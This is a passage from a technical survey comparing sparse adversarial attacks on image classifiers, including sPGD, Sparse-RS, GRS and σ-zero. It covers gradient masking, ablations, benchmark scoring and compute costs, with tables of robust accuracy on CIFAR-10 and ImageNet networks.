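| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.17 | −0.21 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, four trained against L∞ | 0.06 to 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

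The gradient is poor at choosing which pixels to add on every network, and on four of them it is useless or worse. On ImageNet and the L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks, it is much better at choosing which pixels to remove. The error bound cannot explain this difference, because it is the same for removing a pixel as for adding one. A likelier reason is that the search has already kept pixels with large effects, and these are easier to rank than 50,000 unchanged pixels, most of which would have almost no effect if changed.

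The highest add scores can be especially misleading. The next table shows the average change in the margin from adding pixels in the top 0.1% by add score. A negative change helps the attack.

| Network | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | −0.564 | −0.110 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 trained against L∞ | −0.074 | +0.020 |
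| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained against L∞ | −0.079 | +0.053 |

On the CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient overestimates the benefit by a factor of five or six but gets its sign right. On the ImageNet networks, adding these pixels makes the attack worse on average, so an attack that always picked the pixel with the highest score would do badly there.

Choosing a pixel's new colour requires less information than choosing the pixel, because only the sign of the gradient in each channel matters. A random guess at the best of a pixel's eight extreme colours is right 12.5% of the time. The gradient's signs gave the best colour 26% to 36% of the time on the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, and 15% to 23% of the time on ImageNet. On sAT and sTRADES, the signs were no better than chance.

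The drop scores also help explain when sPGD works. sPGD is stronger than Sparse-RS on five of the CIFAR-10 networks, and all five have a rank correlation for removals of 0.36 or higher. On the other seven networks, Sparse-RS is stronger and the correlation never exceeds 0.25. This makes sense because sPGD updates a changed pixel's mask score using the same product of gradient and change. When that product poorly measures the pixel's contribution, sPGD keeps the wrong pixels.

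### Why sPGD fails on networks trained against it

Zhong and Liu trained sAT and sTRADES using sPGD attacks with 20 iterations. The attacks could change up to 120 pixels during training, but only 20 in the tests. sAT learns to classify the attacked images correctly. sTRADES learns from the original images, with a penalty when its outputs for the original and attacked versions differ.

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) later tried to make this kind of training work with one attack step instead of 20. The table compares the robust accuracy (%) of networks from both papers on CIFAR-10 against attacks that can change up to 20 pixels.

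| Training | No attack | Sparse-RS | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, 20 steps | 84.5 | 36.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 89.8 | 61.8 | 84.6 | 81.7 |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise, 20 steps | 82.2 | 66.1 | 74.1 | 72.2 |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise, 1 step | 82.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 68.4 |

A tester who used only sPGD would think sAT was about twice as robust as it is. Gradient attacks should do at least as well as random search, because an attacker with access to gradients can do everything that an attacker without them can. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists gradient attacks doing worse as a sign of gradient masking.

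Another warning sign is an attack that barely improves when its budget rises. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* raised the budget on sAT from 5 to 30 pixels, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 19.5% under Sparse-RS, but only from 80.1% to 72.0% under the better version of sPGD.

Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the pixel budget. The set of allowed perturbations is not convex, so projecting onto it can move an attack far from the gradient direction. The newer paper attributes the masking to sPGD accepting every step. On sAT and sTRADES, the gradient tends to rank pixels backwards, which leads to bad choices that sPGD cannot reject.

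The evidence favours the second explanation. GRS has the same pixel budget but never projects, and it reduces the accuracy of sTRADES to 58.0%. Accuracy rose to 87.2% when GRS accepted every proposal. An attack that never projects can therefore still fail on this network because it accepts bad steps.

Neither explanation accounts for why training makes the gradient misleading, but the one-step experiments suggest a reason. A network trained with a plain one-step version of sAT classified 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack but none under sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). Scaling down the one-step perturbations didn't produce strong attacks either, and sAA changed very different pixels from the one-step attack. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels, so the network learned to resist changes that did not matter.

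Using soft labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes, and adding random noise to the training images nearly closed the gap between sPGD and Sparse-RS (last row of the table). Gradient masking is therefore avoidable in networks trained against sparse attacks. Zhong and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smoother training loss. But they measured how smoothly the loss changes with the network's parameters, which doesn't show that it also changes more smoothly with the pixels.

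### What a simple check is worth

A simplified model shows why checking each step matters so much in an attack. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are helpful, meaning that changing any one of them lowers the margin by the same amount. The attack may change 20 pixels, and at least 10 of them must be helpful for it to succeed. Suppose also that the gradient contains no information about which pixels are helpful.

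If the attack accepts every step, each set it tries is no better than a random one. The chance that a random set of 20 contains at least 10 helpful pixels is at most

C(20, 10)·(50/1024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

where C(20, 10) = 184,756 is the number of ways to choose 10 pixels out of 20. That is about one success in 70 million tries.

Now suppose the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps a swap only if the margin falls. With j helpful pixels already in the set, a swap succeeds if it removes one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful ones outside. The probability is

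(20 − j)/20 · (50 − j)/1004

Finding the first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps on average, and finding the tenth takes about 45. The whole search takes about 300 steps because the attack keeps every helpful pixel it finds.

On real networks, the effect of a swap is close to the sum of the effects of its two parts, as assumed in the model. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 between the swap's effect and that sum. But real pixels differ in how much they help, and a search that only accepts improvements can get stuck where no single swap lowers the margin. The 300 steps illustrate the value of checking but are not a forecast for a real attack.

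### How GRS works

GRS uses the gradient to suggest swaps and the true margin to decide whether to keep them:

1. Choose k pixels at random, give them random valid colours, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Set the number of pixels to swap, q. It starts as a large share of k and falls to 1 as the run goes on.
3. Compute add scores for the unchanged pixels and drop scores for the changed ones.
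4. Draw q pixels to add, favouring high add scores, and q pixels to remove, favouring low drop scores. Skip any pixel that the attack has already proposed since it last accepted a swap.
5. Set every channel of each new pixel to 0 or 1, whichever the gradient predicts will lower the margin.
6. Run the network on the new image. If the margin is lower, keep the image and its gradient. Otherwise, go back to the previous image.
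7. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the iterations run out.

While the margin is 0.5 or more, the scores use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rather than the gradient of the margin, but step 6 always compares margins. GRS takes its schedule for q from Sparse-RS. The GRS paper describes q as a share that starts at 80% and repeatedly halves. The schedule published in *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) falls more gradually after the first cuts, dividing the starting value by 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and so on up to 20.

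In the three-pixel example, suppose GRS starts from (0.2, 1, 0), where PGD0 got stuck with small steps, and swaps one pixel at a time. Pixel 3 is the only one it can add. The drop scores are 0.8 for pixel 1 and 3 for pixel 2, so GRS proposes removing pixel 1 with 88% probability. That swap gives (0, 1, 1), which lowers the margin from 1.4 to −0.3, so the attack succeeds. If GRS proposes removing pixel 2 instead, the margin rises to 1.9, so it rejects the swap and tries again.

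The draws in step 4 depend on a temperature T, and a higher T makes them more random. GRS rescales the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then makes each pixel's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its rescaled score. For removals, it reverses the sign of the score first. GRS uses T = 4 for adding pixels, so a pixel with a score two standard deviations above average is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals, where the gradient is often more reliable, it uses T = 1, and the same difference makes a pixel 7.4 times as likely to be drawn.

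A high temperature also limits the damage from a misleading gradient. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the helpful pixels have scores half a standard deviation below average. The attack then proposes helpful pixels at least 86% as often as random choice would at T = 4, but this guarantee falls to 37% at T = 1.

On robust ImageNet networks, the distribution of scores is far from a bell curve. A few pixels have such extreme scores that, even at T = 4, the top 1% of pixels receive 18% to 24% of the probability on three of the four networks. Without step 4's list of recent proposals, GRS would keep proposing the same few pixels after each rejection.

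### Which parts matter

The experimenters removed parts of the attack to see how much each contributes. The table gives robust accuracy in percent after 10,000 steps, with a budget of 5 pixels on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 20 on the other CIFAR-10 networks and 50 on ImageNet.

| Network | Full GRS | Without the list | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0 | 6.1 | 17.5 |
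| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 trained against L∞ | 4.6 | 4.5 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L∞ | 5.0 | 5.4 | 25.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 58.0 | 62.0 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 27.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 trained against L∞ | 4.0 | 5.1 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet, first ResNet-50 trained against L∞ | 7.7 | 9.1 | 22.9 |
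| ImageNet, second ResNet-50 trained against L∞ | 6.7 | 8.7 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet, XCiT trained against L∞ | 26.4 | 26.3 | 43.7 |

Checking each step matters far more than anything else. Without it, GRS fails on an additional 9.1% to 29.2% of images. But this test probably exaggerates how much sPGD loses by accepting every step. On the first L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network in the table, the projected version of sPGD also accepts every step, but it leaves accuracy at 9.4%, compared with 26.1% for GRS without the check. sPGD builds up its mask scores over many steps, whereas GRS draws new pixels at each step and relies on the check to keep the good ones.

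The gradient contributes less. The experimenters measured its effect on the five CIFAR-10 networks using an earlier version of GRS, which had no list, used T = 4 for removals and spent a quarter of its steps adjusting colours. Giving new pixels random extreme colours raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Choosing pixels uniformly at random but still using the gradient for their colours raised it by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Removing the colour-adjustment steps made no significant difference, so the final version spends every step on swaps.

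The list and the lower temperature for removals helped more on ImageNet. Together with dropping the colour adjustments, they lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.8 points at a budget of 50 pixels. Adding pixels at T = 1 as well weakened the attack on two robust ImageNet networks, leaving accuracy at 13.0% and 11.0%, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% when pixels were added at T = 4.

GRS's developers chose these last settings by comparing nine variants on those two networks, which could have favoured settings that happen to suit them. The results on other images suggest this was not a serious problem. The improvement over the earlier version was 3.2 and 1.8 points on the images used for the choice, and 2.3 and 2.8 points on new images. On the three ImageNet networks not used in the comparison, it was 1.6, 1.5 and 0.9 points, although the last difference could be chance. The developers chose the other settings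 on three CIFAR-10 networks, again using separate images for the final tests.

### An unexplained advantage on sTRADES

The measurements suggest that the gradient should help GRS on most CIFAR-10 networks and hurt it on sAT and sTRADES. Before step 1,000, gradient-based swaps led to an improvement 2.1 to 4.6 times as often as Sparse-RS's random swaps on the nine networks trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, but 0.8 to 0.9 times as often on sAT and sTRADES.

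GRS matches Sparse-RS on sAT and beats it by 3.4 points on sTRADES, although the measurements suggest it should do slightly worse on both networks. On sTRADES, GRS alone succeeded on 101 images and Sparse-RS alone on 33. This gap is too large to be chance, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* leaves its cause as an open question. Gradient-based pixel choices, gradient-based colours and the list each improved the attack on sTRADES, even though the first two looked useless or harmful in the measurements.

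The list may explain why a backwards ranking does so little harm. Once GRS swaps one pixel at a time with a budget of 20, it has to propose removing each changed pixel once before it can repeat any, so a bad ranking only delays the right choice by a few steps. The list does not explain why GRS does better than random search.

The experimenters tested single additions and removals at two early points in the search, while GRS swaps several pixels at once early on and runs for up to 10,000 steps. This difference may be part of the answer. The gradient could be more useful for larger swaps or later in the run, but nobody has tested either possibility.

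## How sparsity, success and cost trade off across attacks

Published tests differ on which sparse attack is best. σ-zero came first in its developers' tests and in the AttackBench benchmark. But in a November 2026 comparison, it failed on about three to six times as many correctly classified CIFAR-10 images as sparse-AutoAttack, the ensemble of sparse-PGD (sPGD) and Sparse-RS. The tests used different measures, limits and running times, so both results can be right.

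### What has to match

A fair comparison uses the same networks, images, kind of target and way of counting changes for every attack. For example, a limit of 60 colour values is looser than a limit of 20 pixels, because an attack can spread the 60 values over 60 pixels.

Success rates also depend on which images a test includes. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack succeeds on 60 of those. The success rate is 75% of the correctly classified images, or 80% of all images if the 20 that the network already misclassified count as successes, as they do in the σ-zero tests. The robust accuracy is 20% either way.

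An attack's score also depends on the software used to run it. In AttackBench, L1-APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its original code and about 26% with the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one ART setting, which starts the attack five times at each budget instead of once. The extra starts use up the allowed passes through the network before the attack can try smaller budgets.

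### How averages hide failures

The table shows invented results for three attacks on five images that the network classifies correctly. Each entry is the smallest number of pixels the attack changed in a successful attempt, and a dash means the attack failed.

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean over successes | Median | Unbroken at 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
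| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40 | 14.4 | 6 | 40% |
| B | 3 | 5 | – | – | – | 4 | infinite | 60% |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6.4 | 7 | 0% |

B has the lowest mean pixel count only because its mean leaves out the three hard images, which B fails to break. A breaks all five images and needs fewer pixels than B on the two that B breaks.

Counting failures as infinite makes B's median infinite, which reveals its failures. But a median says little about the harder half of the images. With 10 pixels, C breaks every image and A breaks only three, even though A has the lower median. Robust accuracy at a single limit can also hide differences between attacks. At 5 pixels, all three leave 60% of the images unbroken.

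The σ-zero tests include a real case like B. Cinà and colleagues ran the Brendel–Bethge L0 attack on an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from two starting points. Starting from an image with a different label, the attack succeeded every time and changed a median of 16 colour values. With its default start, it succeeded on only 14.7% of images and often stopped early because it could not find a misclassified image to start from.

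According to Cinà and colleagues, this network misclassifies about 10.3% of unaltered images, which therefore need no changes. These images make up most of the 14.7% counted as successes, so the median over successes alone would be zero, which would rank the failed run above every working attack. Cinà and colleagues count failures as infinite, which gives this run an infinite median. The default start isn't always worse. On one MNIST network it succeeded every time with a median of 18, while the other start gave a median of 89.

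Which attack is stronger can also depend on the pixel limit. Zhong and Liu ran CornerSearch and PGD0 on an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network at three limits. With 10 pixels, CornerSearch was stronger, failing on 47.3% of images while PGD0 failed on 53.5%. With 15 pixels, PGD0 was stronger, failing on 35.4% of images compared with 38.9% for CornerSearch. Its lead grew with 20 pixels, where it failed on 22.5% and CornerSearch on 34.5%.

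### AttackBench's score

AttackBench's score uses the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, so it does not depend on a single limit. Let ρ be the network's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ the size at which the ideal attack, made up of the best result for each image, has broken every image. The score is

(ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the ideal curve)

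with both areas running from 0 to ε₀. In the five-image example, the ideal attack needs 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 pixels, so ε₀ is 9. The area under each curve is the average pixel count, with anything above 9 counted as 9. That gives 5.8 for the ideal attack, 6 for A, 7 for B and 6.4 for C, and scores of 94%, 63% and 81%.

A wins, even though it needs 20 and 40 pixels on images that C breaks with 8 and 9. The measurement stops at 9, so 10 pixels and 40 pixels count the same. In a test with thousands of images, the hardest image may raise ε₀ far above the typical pixel count. If ε₀ were 200, an attack that used 7 pixels where 5 were enough would lose about 1% on that image, while a failure would lose 100%. The score would then depend mostly on how rarely an attack fails.

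The ideal attack is also only as good as the attacks used to build it. For L0, AttackBench ran six implementations of five attacks: σ-zero, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), VFGA, PGD0 and PDPGD. The L0 results include neither sPGD nor the L0 version of Brendel–Bethge. σ-zero's score of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 means that the other four attacks seldom beat it, not that it comes within 2% of the smallest possible perturbation. Three of the benchmark's authors also developed σ-zero.

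AttackBench searches for the smallest budget at which PGD0 succeeds. It starts with a budget of 100, doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success, and then narrows the range. Because the passes are split over ten runs, PGD0 gets about 100 steps at each budget, while σ-zero gets 1,000 steps in one run.

The L1 test was broader, with 21 implementations on CIFAR-10. The table gives scores in percent on each of the test's five networks. ALMA is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the weight on misclassification as it runs.

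| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Trained for unseen attacks | Defence that hides gradients | Trained on augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 96 | 91 | 93 | 90 | 97 |
| L1-APGD | 96 | 83 | 89 | 91 | 97 |
| FMN | 97 | 75 | 94 | 91 | 95 |
| Elastic-net, Foolbox | 82 | 61 | 48 | 83 | 86 |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 83 | 71 | 89 | 10 | 85 |
| ALMA | 97 | 55 | 87 | 17 | 96 |

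ALMA and FMN tie for first on the undefended network. PDPGD comes first on average because it does badly on none of the five networks. Success rate without a size limit is a poor measure of an attack. For example, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack succeeded on 92% of images against the defence that hides gradients, but it scored only 10% because its perturbations were so large.

### The November 2026 comparison

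*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* has the most recent results under pixel limits. It covers untargeted attacks on nine defended CIFAR-10 networks and four defended ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps, the older ones using their official code, and every success was checked again. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with a limit of 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. The sPGD column shows the better of that attack's two versions.

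| Network | σ-zero | PGD0 | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, PreAct ResNet-18 | 23.3 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, ResNet-18 | 23.4 | 21.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, WideResNet A | 20.1 | 27.6 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, WideResNet B | 18.8 | 25.7 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, XCiT | 28.3 | 23.4 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
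| CIFAR-10, L2, PreAct ResNet-18 | 31.3 | 20.6 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, ResNet-18 | 26.9 | 15.1 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, WideResNet C | 37.1 | 29.5 | 10.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, WideResNet D | 35.4 | 24.4 | 15.4 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.7 | 48.2 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, L∞, ResNet-18 | 5.5 | 26.7 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
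| ImageNet, L∞, ResNet-50 A | 8.1 | 36.6 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, L∞, ResNet-50 B | 6.9 | 29.7 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, L∞, XCiT | 37.2 | 55.1 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

PGD0 is far behind σ-zero in AttackBench, but here it beats σ-zero on six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks. This test suits PGD0 much better because it counts pixels and gives PGD0 100 restarts of 100 steps at a single budget. On ImageNet, PGD0 falls far behind again, while σ-zero matches GRS on both defended ResNet-50 networks and does better than sPGD or Sparse-RS alone.

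GRS was significantly stronger than the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble in eight of the paper's 18 main settings, level with it in nine and weaker in one. The settings are the 14 in the table, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 5 and 10 pixels, and the two CIFAR-10 networks trained on sPGD. The significance test uses only images that exactly one of the two attacks broke. Over all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS alone broke 455 images and the ensemble alone broke 263.

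GRS lost to the ensemble on the L2-trained ResNet-18, where it left 6.4% of images unbroken, compared with 4.7% for the ensemble. The unprojected version of sPGD alone also beat GRS there, at 5.8%. On the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, GRS lost to the ensemble again when the limit rose to 100 pixels, leaving 0.9% of images unbroken compared with 0.3%. At 50 pixels on that network, one of three GRS runs with different random seeds was significantly weaker than the ensemble.

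None of these attacks finds every successful perturbation. If an image counts as broken when either GRS or the ensemble breaks it, robust accuracy on the ImageNet XCiT network falls to 23.4%, three points lower than with GRS alone.

The results for the older attacks agree well with Zhong and Liu's earlier tests, which included eight of the nine CIFAR-10 networks. The two papers' figures differ by at most 1.2 points for sparse-AutoAttack and 2.3 for PGD0, despite different numbers of images and different restarts, so Zhong and Liu's results for two other attacks can reasonably be compared with the newer results. On those eight networks at 20 pixels, SAIF left 39% to 60% of images unbroken and SparseFool left 49% to 64%. SparseFool cannot target a set number of pixels, so Zhong and Liu cut its finished perturbations down to 20, which probably made many successful ones fail.

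### Why σ-zero's rank changes

Cinà and colleagues say that σ-zero beat its fixed-budget rivals in 17 of 18 configurations, but their two main tables for this test list 26 combinations of network and limit. σ-zero is best or joint best in 22 of them. In the other four, it loses to sPGD at all three limits on one L1-trained CIFAR-10 network and to Sparse-RS at one limit on an MNIST network. The result is still strong, and its contrast with the 2026 figures needs explaining.

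Much of the explanation is probably that σ-zero counts colour values instead of pixels. Suppose it finds two successful images, one that changes 30 values in 30 pixels and another that changes 36 values in 12 pixels. σ-zero keeps the first because it changes fewer values, so the attack fails under a 20-pixel limit that the second image would have met. σ-zero also had no limit to aim for in the 2026 test, while Cinà and colleagues stopped it as soon as it succeeded within the limit.

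None of the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks appears in both papers, but the ImageNet XCiT network does. The table gives its robust accuracy in percent.

| Limit | Steps | σ-zero | Better sPGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 colour values | 1,000 (Sparse-RS 2,000) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 54.1 |
| 150 colour values | 1,000 (Sparse-RS 2,000) | 14.2 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| 50 pixels | 10,000 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 |

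Fifty pixels hold 150 colour values, so any perturbation that meets the 50-pixel limit also meets the 150-value limit, which makes the pixel limit harder to meet. Under the pixel limit, σ-zero's success rate drops 23 points even with ten times as many steps, while sPGD's drops only 6.5. Sparse-RS improves despite the harder limit, presumably because it was given five times as many steps, which help a random search a great deal. The papers used different ImageNet images, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

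The comparisons also include different attacks. σ-zero's clearest wins are over other minimum-norm attacks, such as FMN and Brendel–Bethge, but the 2026 comparison includes neither. The evidence suggests that σ-zero is the best of the attacks tested for finding how few colour values must change to alter a network's label, while GRS or sparse-AutoAttack is better for measuring accuracy at a fixed number of changed pixels.

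### Passes and seconds

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures compute in forward passes and counts a backward pass as two. A step of sPGD or GRS takes one of each, so it uses 3 units, while a step of Sparse-RS uses 1. When every attack in sparse-AutoAttack fails on an image, the ensemble therefore uses 7 units for every 3 that GRS uses.

AttackBench instead counts forward and backward passes equally towards its limit of 2,000, which hides some differences in computation. On CIFAR-10, VFGA averaged 388 forward passes and 18 backward passes, or 424 units, compared with 2,997 for σ-zero. VFGA scored 80.2%, so it achieved much of σ-zero's result with about a seventh of the computation, although it failed on 5.6% of images.

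Wall-clock time also depends on the code. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports these times in seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on an L40 graphics card.

| Network | sPGD, projected | Sparse-RS | GRS | All three ensemble members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, ResNet-18 | 138 | 423 | 139 | 699 |
| L∞, PreAct ResNet-18 | 172 | 277 | 166 | 622 |
| Ordinary, 5 pixels | 117 | 292 | 138 | 527 |

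Sparse-RS is the slowest single attack, although each of its steps uses a third as many units of computation. GRS is 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than Sparse-RS, while the unit counts suggest a factor of 7/3, or about 2.3. Much of GRS's speed advantage is due to Sparse-RS's official code.

These times also apply only if every member of the ensemble attacks every image. In normal use, the unprojected version of sPGD goes first, and on the L∞-trained PreAct ResNet-18 it leaves only 15.7% of images for the other two. GRS therefore saves less time in normal use than in the table, but it is hard to say how much less, because the remaining images take the longest.

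Running times from different papers are even harder to compare. The projected version of sPGD took 42 minutes per 1,000 images in Zhong and Liu's test and two to three minutes in the newer one, although both used the same batch size and 10,000 iterations. The older graphics card and the sPGD-trained network in the first test probably explain much of the gap.

Gradient-guided random search does better still with nearly equal computation. The earlier version of GRS, run for 23,000 steps (6.9 units) on the 13 CIFAR-10 settings, was significantly stronger than the ensemble on eight, level on four and weaker on the L2-trained ResNet-18. Two separate runs of 10,000 steps used only 6 units and beat the single long run on nine settings, so restarting usually helped more than adding steps.

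### The attacks side by side

The costs in this table are in forward-pass units per step. They leave out calculations between passes, which make Brendel–Bethge slow.

| Attack | Aim | What it limits or minimizes | Cost per step | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | smallest perturbation | changed pixels | 3, over many inner runs | permanently fixes pixels it may need later |
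| Elastic-net | smallest perturbation | L1 and squared L2 norms | 3, for nine values of c | often changes many pixels |
| SparseFool | smallest perturbation | L1 norm | 1, plus 2 for each label's gradient | never undoes changes based on an outdated plane |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary, L1 | smallest perturbation | L1 norm | 4, more in some libraries | finds only large perturbations when gradients mislead |
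| Brendel–Bethge | smallest perturbation | changed colour values or L1 norm | about 3 | stops if it has no misclassified starting image |
| SLIDE | fixed budget | L1 norm | 3 | depends on the share of values it changes per step |
| L1-APGD | fixed budget | L1 norm | 3 | weak when gradients mislead |
| PGD0 | fixed budget | changed pixels | 3 | gets stuck on its early choice of pixels |
| FMN | smallest perturbation | changed colour values or L1 norm | 3 | drops small changes that matter |
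| SAIF | fixed budget | sum of a soft mask | 3, plus 1 for each shorter step it tries | gets trapped on defended networks |
| sPGD | fixed budget | changed pixels | 3 | fails on networks trained on sPGD |
| σ-zero | smallest perturbation | changed colour values | 3 | may use too many pixels for a pixel limit |
| Homotopy | smallest perturbation | changed colour values, with a cap on each | 3 | the cap leads to high counts |
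| Sparse-RS (no gradients) | fixed budget | changed pixels | 1 | slow on large images |
| GRS | fixed budget | changed pixels | 3 | weaker than the ensemble on a few settings |

No common test covers all of these attacks. The L0 results of AttackBench and the tests of σ-zero, sPGD and GRS omit the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, so its rank on current networks is unknown. They also omit the homotopy attack. FMN and the L0 version of Brendel–Bethge have results that count changed colour values, but these tests include none for them under a pixel limit, where they might compare less well with other attacks, as σ-zero did. Only its developers have tested GRS. All these comparisons are untargeted.

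L1 and L0 attacks are also rarely compared with each other. AttackBench ranks L1 attacks only by total change. The σ-zero tests include the elastic-net attack and SparseFool, but not L1-APGD or the L1 version of PDPGD, the two strongest L1 attacks in AttackBench. Neither set of tests shows how many pixels those two attacks need to change compared with σ-zero or GRS.

A simple experiment that is still missing is to make σ-zero count pixels instead of individual colour values. Its smooth count could add up the squared changes to a pixel's three colours before applying the formula, and its threshold could remove the changes to whole pixels at a time. Running this version under the 2026 pixel limits would show how much of σ-zero's deficit comes from the unit it counts and how much from its search method.
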